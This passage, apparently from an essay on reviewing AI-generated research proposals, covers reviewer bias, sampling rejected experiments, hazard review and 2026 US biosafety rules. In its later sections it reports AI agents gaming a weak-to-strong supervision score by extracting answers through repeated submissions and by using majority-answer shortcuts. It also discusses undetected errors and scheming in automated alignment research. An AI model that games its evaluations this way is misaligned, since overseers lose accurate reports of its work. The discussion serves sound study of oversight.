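This is cleaner evidence of a penalty for the source than any of the studies of scientists, because the papers were otherwise identical. In a simulation, one AI reviewer made the decision and one paper disclosed an agent's work. Where the penalty was significant, disclosure led to the rejection of 8 to 18 percentage points more of the otherwise accepted papers than a repeat review did. The choice of reviewer mattered even more, since Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 96% of the papers "weak accept" or better and Claude Haiku 5.5 only 7%. Earlier, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written entirely by language models gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, whatever its quality.

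Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether such a statement alone changes human reviewers' ratings. The related evidence they cite is mixed. In real peer review, people gave weak papers lower ratings when the papers contained detectable AI text, but they didn't do this with strong papers. Machine-learning experts did not rate abstracts lower when told that AI had written or edited them.

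### Hiding the source

If a label changes how people judge identical text, hiding it should help. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews studies in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned the source. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) suggests that some of the difference arises because people trust text more when it is labelled as human. Among 415 people who rated their trust in online comments, the average rating was 3.69 for comments labelled as human, 2.88 for those labelled as AI and 2.71 for unlabelled ones. The difference between the AI-labelled and unlabelled comments was not significant. Hiding the source would therefore remove an unearned advantage for human proposals even if nobody were prejudiced against AI.

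Hiding a proposal's source would not make reviewers fairer to unfamiliar ideas. The evaluators at the medical school worked without names and still gave the most novel proposals low scores. Hiding the source also hides the AI system's record, which may be the best evidence about an opaque proposal. A laboratory can keep that evidence by having reviewers judge the content first, then having someone else reveal the source and adjust the estimate for its record.

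### Estimating before reading the AI's argument

A reviewer can also write down a probability after reading the description of the experiment but before reading the AI's argument that it will work. Otherwise, she might not notice how far the argument moves her. Suppose she writes 3%, then says 30% after reading the argument. Her odds have risen from 3 in 97 to 30 in 70, so she has treated the argument as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 14. She can then ask whether the system writes arguments this good 14 times as often for ideas that work as for ideas that don't.

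The film experiments did not test this order, so they can't show that it would bring back "I don't know". The evidence is better for keeping reviewers' first estimates separate. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) showed expert evaluators of grant proposals the scores that others had supposedly given. Evaluators lowered their own scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. A panel that shares scores early will therefore tend towards rejection, whether or not the critics are right.

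Giving reviewers some control may reduce dismissal. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three studies that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A laboratory could let scientists adjust an AI proposal before deciding on it, but they might remove whatever makes it unusual. For example, a physicist adjusting one of Urania's detectors might well have removed the extra three-kilometre ring first. The laboratory should therefore keep the original version and test both if it can afford to.

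### Separate scores and written reasons

A single merit score combines how likely a proposal is to work with how much it would matter. A reviewer might give 4 out of 10 both to an idea with a 50% chance of a minor result and to one with a 2% chance of a major result. If she estimates probability and importance separately, a funder can use the two estimates to calculate whether each idea is worth testing. The funder can also later compare the probabilities with the results, which isn't possible with a score of 4. None of the studies above tested whether separate estimates lead to better choices, so this reasoning is the only support for them here. Separate estimates also won't help if the reviewer lets her opinion of one affect the other.

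Requiring reviewers to state in writing exactly where they expect an experiment to fail can expose unfounded dismissals. A colleague can check "the enzyme breaks down at 60 degrees and this reaction needs 90", but "this isn't how the field approaches the problem" gives no evidence that the experiment will fail. Approvals need reasons too, and "the system recommends it" is an equally weak one unless the system has a relevant track record.

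Prompting reviewers to improve their reasons can have some effect. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. But the reasons in a more informative review may not be the ones that led to the reviewer's judgment. Leysen and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges preferred answers labelled as written by a human or an expert, but didn't mention the label in their justifications. People may also be influenced by such labels without realising it.

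### Running some of the rejected experiments

Deference comes to light sooner or later, when accepted proposals fail, but dismissal stays hidden as long as nobody runs the rejected ones. Suppose two panels each review 200 proposals:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and worked | 5 | 5 |
| Accepted and failed | 15 | 15 |
| Rejected but would have worked | 2 | 20 |
| Rejected and would have failed | 178 | 160 |

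The laboratory normally sees only the first two rows, where the panels look equally good. If the break-even probability is 5%, Panel A was right to reject its 180 proposals as a group, since about 1% of them would have worked, but Panel B was wrong to reject its group, since 11% would have. Hiding sources, separating scores or demanding reasons might help Panel B choose as well as Panel A, but the laboratory would have to run some of the rejected proposals to find out.

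A random sample of 20 rejected proposals would contain no successes 79% of the time for Panel A, but only 8% of the time for Panel B. A single success would prove little, because the test is whether the success rate is higher than both the panel's stated probabilities and the break-even point.

Journals can follow up their rejections more easily, because authors usually send a rejected paper somewhere else. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) traced 331 rejected papers and found that other journals had published 243 of them. Over three years, these papers had a relative citation rate of 1.1, compared with 1.6 for the papers the journal had accepted. *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2010) found that, judging by later citations, 78% of a leading chemistry journal's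 acceptances were correct. It adds that a journal's success also depends on how many of its submissions are good and how many it accepts.

Citation counts don't reliably show whether a paper was wrongly rejected, because better-known journals attract more citations and novel papers often take years to be cited. Rejected proposals are also harder to track than rejected papers. According to research that Boudreau and colleagues cite, scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. An AI system's proposal may have no author to take it elsewhere. The laboratory or its funder therefore has to pay for the follow-up.

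If reviewers write down their reasons, the laboratory can sample rejected proposals more efficiently. Suppose Panel B rejected 120 proposals for a specific flaw and 60 only because they were unfamiliar. The laboratory could test 5 chosen at random from the first group and 15 from the second. If none of the 5 and 3 of the 15 worked, it would estimate that about 12 of the 60 unfamiliar proposals would have worked, and it should start testing more proposals of that kind. Five tests are too few to show that the panel was right to reject the first group, so the laboratory should keep sampling it in later rounds. It should leave out any proposal that the panel rejected as dangerous, since such an experiment may be unsafe to run precisely because it is likely to work.

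## Experiments that are unsafe to run or hard to check

Running a random sample of rejected proposals is a good way to find out what reviewers get wrong, as long as the worst outcome is a wasted test. Most of the case for testing unlikely ideas depends on that condition and on being able to trust the result. But some experiments can harm people, and others produce results that nobody can reliably judge.

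### Tests that can cost more than their price

The break-even rule weighed a test's expected payoff against its cost. If the test can also cause harm of size D with probability h, it is worth running only when

$$pV + (1-p)W - hD > c$$

Suppose a test costs 1 and has a 4% chance of a success worth 1,000, and a failure yields nothing useful. If an accident is impossible, the expected gain after costs is 39. If an accident could do damage worth 1 million, the laboratory should refuse the test unless the chance of an accident is below 39 in a million, or about 1 in 25,600. Experts can't distinguish a risk that small from 1 in 2,500 by intuition. Learning the risk from experience would also be slow, since it would take about 77,000 similar tests without an accident to be 95% sure that the risk was low enough.

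Opaque proposals make this worse:

1. To limit the harm an experiment might do, reviewers must know which outcomes are possible, or know of something that limits the harm whatever the outcome.
2. With an opaque proposal, they often don't know which outcomes are possible.
3. So unless something else limits the harm, they can't say how bad it could be.

Counterintuitive proposals carry a similar risk. An expert who expects an experiment to fail will often assume it is harmless for the same reason. If she is wrong and the experiment works, it may also cause harm.

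The exception in step 1 covers a lot of science. A physicist who can't explain one of Urania's detectors still knows how powerful its laser is, so the worst likely outcome is that the detector doesn't work and the money is wasted. But when an experiment involves something that can copy itself, such as a virus, starting with a small amount doesn't limit the harm, because that amount can grow.

Theory can sometimes supply the limit. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. A commenter on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that army officers had to take the physicists' word for it. Other physicists could at least check the calculation. If no human could follow an AI system's argument that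 its proposed experiment was safe, reviewers would have to trust the system that proposed the experiment to judge its safety too.

An experiment may also harm people who have no say in whether it is run. A laboratory pays for its own failed tests, but an escaped microbe mostly harms the neighbours, so a laboratory that considers only its own losses will run too many dangerous experiments.

### Containment, smaller scale and reversible steps

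Labs can run a possibly dangerous experiment behind barriers, which works if the barriers would hold whatever happened inside. But biologists choose a level of containment according to how dangerous they expect an organism to be, and reviewers of an opaque proposal don't know what to expect. They can choose a stricter level than seems necessary, though this makes the work slower and more expensive. Physical barriers also can't contain the knowledge that a dangerous method works.

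Another option is to run a smaller version of the experiment. Early drug trials start with low doses because a low dose usually does less harm. Starting small protects less against anything that multiplies, and a small test may not answer the question. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may not respond as a patient would. A trial in patients is much more informative but can kill someone if the drug is bad.

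A laboratory can also proceed in reversible steps, checking after each one whether to continue. This works only if a warning sign appears before the damage does. Some steps, such as releasing an organism or publishing a result, cannot be reversed.

These precautions make many experiments safe enough to run, but they work best when reviewers know what kind of harm to guard against.

### Why hazard review should come first

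If a panel gives each proposal one overall score, high merit can make up for poor safety. Suppose the panel rates merit and safety out of 10 and averages them. A proposal with 9 for merit and 3 for safety scores 6, and ranks above one with 5 for merit and 6 for safety, which scores 5.5. Proposers could therefore get a dangerous experiment approved by exaggerating its benefits. Separate reviewers who judge safety without seeing the merit score would not make that trade-off.

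The two reviews also need different knowledge. A virologist may know whether a result would be interesting but not be the best person to assess a building's air filters.

Triage should check for hazards first because it sends uncertain proposals to a cheap pilot, which may itself be dangerous. A lottery among proposals that experts cannot judge could also select a dangerous experiment.

The main objection to having reviewers consider only hazards is that they have no reason to approve anything risky, even though developing vaccines often requires work with dangerous microbes. A laboratory can address this objection by using the hazard review to sort proposals. It sends those with no special hazard to ordinary merit review, rejects those with an unacceptable hazard, and has a separate body weigh risks against benefits for the rest.

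### The American rules in 2026

The United States has a version of this system, mainly for federally funded research. *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (Congressional Research Service, May 2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties. A programme for listed agents and toxins was a partial exception, and the other rules generally did not cover privately funded research.

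Local committees do much of the routine oversight. Institutions with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) need a biosafety committee to oversee work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, alongside the committees that protect human subjects and animals. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending this oversight to all biohazards, including in privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money, while cutting paperwork for low-risk research. According to Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software, the draft would have NIH review work in advance if it involves novel agents with no recommended containment level. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still described the draft as under consideration.

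Separate rules cover dual-use research, whose results could help people do harm as well as good. In July 2026, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier rules. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society.

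Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the work meets or might meet the definition. If so, the researcher and an institutional committee of at least five qualified members analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, they also prepare a fuller assessment, including a plan to prevent the dangerous outcome. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. This body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements that report no such risk. If funded work turns out to meet the definition, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A violation can lead to the loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

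The initial hazard check comes before merit review, but someone who wants the grant carries it out. The audits reduce this conflict of interest but don't eliminate it.

The full system isn't running yet. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, but in late November Harvard Medical School was still telling institutions to watch for it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps potentially dangerous projects on hold until NIH has its own rules. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, counts 40 such projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also cites the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports tighter rules and thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict.

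### Whether the rules cover AI proposals

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research applies to any plan to make or modify a dangerous biological agent, even if the plan came from computational work, so an AI-written protocol gets the same review as a human-written one when someone asks to carry it out. The policy does not cover purely computational research, including the design of new agents, unless that research involves a foreign institution, person or country on the government's list. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group drawn from several agencies will monitor how AI and biology interact.

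That is sensible in principle, since the danger depends on the experiment and not on its author. But under the policy, whether research "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome depends on what relevant experts would expect, and outcomes they consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely" don't count. Those expectations are least reliable for counterintuitive and opaque proposals, so a dangerous one could escape review. Research deliberately aimed at one of the banned outcomes counts as dangerous however unlikely it is to succeed, so this gap mainly concerns harmful outcomes that nobody intended.

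This definition also works less well when there are many proposals. Experts could fairly call a dangerous outcome highly unlikely if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, but a programme that ran 1,000 experiments with that risk would have a 63% chance of at least one.

A researcher who doesn't understand an AI system's protocol can't honestly certify that it is safe. The policy requires a determination and has no category for protocols that nobody can assess. The cautious course is to treat such a protocol as potentially dangerous and send it for review.

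NIH's rule on AI-written applications concerns originality. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH doesn't consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas, and it may pursue violations as research misconduct. It also limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, which stops one person from flooding the agency with machine-written proposals. But the originality rule may discourage researchers from saying where an idea came from, which is information hazard reviewers could use.

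Another safeguard is screening laboratories' orders for synthetic DNA. Under a U.S. policy from November 2026, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and related material from approved suppliers that screen orders. The deadline is July 2027, or October 2027 for machines that make DNA in the laboratory. Screening checks the material ordered, whether a person or an AI system designed it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy covers only federally funded science. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to Americans.

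### Nine agents and a score to improve

Many experiments can't hurt anyone, but their results can still mislead. A study from April 2026 shows how this can happen even when success has a clear numerical measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on "weak-to-strong supervision". In this problem, a weak AI model trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

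$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model after weak supervision} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model got 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 80% when trained on correct answers, a strong model that reached 70% would score 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days and a total of 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, the agents had recovered 97%. They were free to invent methods and could check their scores as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in the full paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that these unlimited checks in effect let the agents tune their methods to the test.

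The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in code, which was still about twice the human result. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made performance worse in code. It relied on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much poorer for code. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been noise. This trial tested only one idea, with a simple way of scoring answers, so it doesn't rule out the approach at that scale.

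The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the weak model. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents found the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. The team disqualified the entries it caught. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

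Agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, which may be the most interesting result for triage. The paper doesn't count the directions that failed as expected, so we still can't tell how often rejected proposals would have succeeded.

One method, which recovered 75% of the gap, seemed alien to the researchers. It kept the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the strong model groups similar examples. The researchers could still understand it, and they found that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. Anthropic warns that this may not last, and that ideas too hard for people to verify could produce an "alien science". Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work easy to follow as well as successful.

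### Errors that reviewers do not notice

The researchers caught the agents' tricks because they had correct answers and could inspect the methods. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers research that has no such answers. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where people can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but the paper focuses on those where human judgement is systematically wrong.

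Their example is deciding whether the next AI model is safe to deploy, and in particular whether it is "scheming", or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, and have to judge how much those substitutes reveal.
2. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements.
3. AI agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, but not the ones they miss.
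4. The resulting safety assessment can therefore look convincing and still be badly wrong, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone.

An AI proposer with aims of its own could also steer which experiments a laboratory runs, but this argument doesn't depend on the AI having such aims.

An invented example shows how step 3 misleads reviewers. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and reviewers notice 80. Training removes 76 of the errors they notice and 2 of the 20 they miss, which leaves 4 that they notice and 18 that they miss. The agent now makes only 22 errors, but reviewers who still believe they catch 80% will find 4 and conclude that they have missed one, when they have missed 18.

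Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones for other reasons too. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. They can also produce more research than anyone can read carefully, and some of it may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

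Combining many correct studies can also lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a hidden assumption. Suppose the chance that a model is scheming is 30%, and ten reassuring papers all rest on an assumption with a 10% chance of being false. If the assumption is true, the papers rule out scheming. If it is false, their results would have been reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. Given the papers, the chance of scheming is about 4%. A reviewer who treated them as ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would put the chance below 1 in 100,000.

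The argument is stronger on why such errors would stay hidden than on how common they would be, which nobody has measured. Reviewers might also respond by trusting all AI research less. They would then be less overconfident, but would learn little from thousands of papers if they couldn't tell the sound ones from the flawed ones.

### Conclusions that are unsafe to verify

Scientists usually correct their mistakes by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. This works less well when the decisive test is too dangerous to run, because indirect tests leave errors that nobody notices. For example, if a safety assessment for a very capable AI system is wrong, developers may find out only after they have deployed it.

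*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* contrasts this with research on making AI more useful. Someone training a system to make money can test it with a pretend trading account, then a real one, and eventually a whole company. Each step is riskier but gives more direct feedback, and a failure is usually survivable. Research on controlling a superhuman system may have no such sequence of tests, because deploying a dangerous system would cause a catastrophe that nobody could correct afterwards.

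How serious this is depends partly on how much AI systems change between versions. Experience with the current version is decent evidence about its successor if the successor is only slightly more capable, but earlier tests may miss new abilities if there is a large jump. The seriousness also depends on how well results on measurable goals carry over to goals that nobody can measure, and the disappointing production test of the April method is a small reason for caution.

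### Starting with questions that have objective tests

A more hopeful reply is to automate crisp tasks first. Wen and colleagues argue that this frees people to work on vaguer problems that need their judgement. They also hope a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help train agents for those problems. Benchmarks already measure many failures that matter for AI safety, including the ten that Chen and colleagues gave their agents in August. In other sciences, a large share of AI proposals also have an objective test, such as whether a protein binds to its target.

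Bowkis and colleagues reply that crisp tasks contain fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to decide what to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Agents may eventually design the measures of success themselves, and a flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that relied on it. This is a good reason not to treat success on crisp tasks as proof of skill on fuzzy ones, but a laboratory can still start with crisp tasks as long as it keeps separate records for the two kinds.

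For fuzzy tasks, Bowkis and colleagues propose practising on questions with known answers. Non-experts could supervise agents on work that experts can grade, or agents could continue finished research projects whose results came out after the agents' training data ended. Another approach is to break a fuzzy question into parts that are easier to judge. However, some parts may still be fuzzy, and nobody has a satisfactory way to recombine uncertain answers that share sources of error.

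### Protecting the test from the proposer

A proposer should never be able to alter the test of its own ideas. In the April study, the agents had no access to the correct answers or the scoring program, but they still extracted answers by submitting repeatedly. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully. A laboratory should therefore hold back a final test whose scores the agents never see.

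The data for that test should come from a different source. Wen and colleagues held out harder mathematics and code questions, but methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. The same shortcut might work even on a new dataset, since the most common answer to a mathematics question is often right in other datasets too. Someone therefore has to read the method and check that it matches its description. This is easier if the agent must finalize the description before the run, as in the August study.

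A different laboratory can also check the result by independently repeating the experiment with its own materials. If the experiment is dangerous, repeating it doubles the exposure to harm, so the repeat needs its own hazard review.

When there is no objective test, a laboratory can still measure how well its reviewers find errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a body of research while another tries to find them. Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, along with 30 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the research contained about 50 genuine errors, and the reviewers missed about 20. But if the genuine errors come from an AI system whose training has already removed the kinds of errors people notice, the reviewers have probably missed many more.
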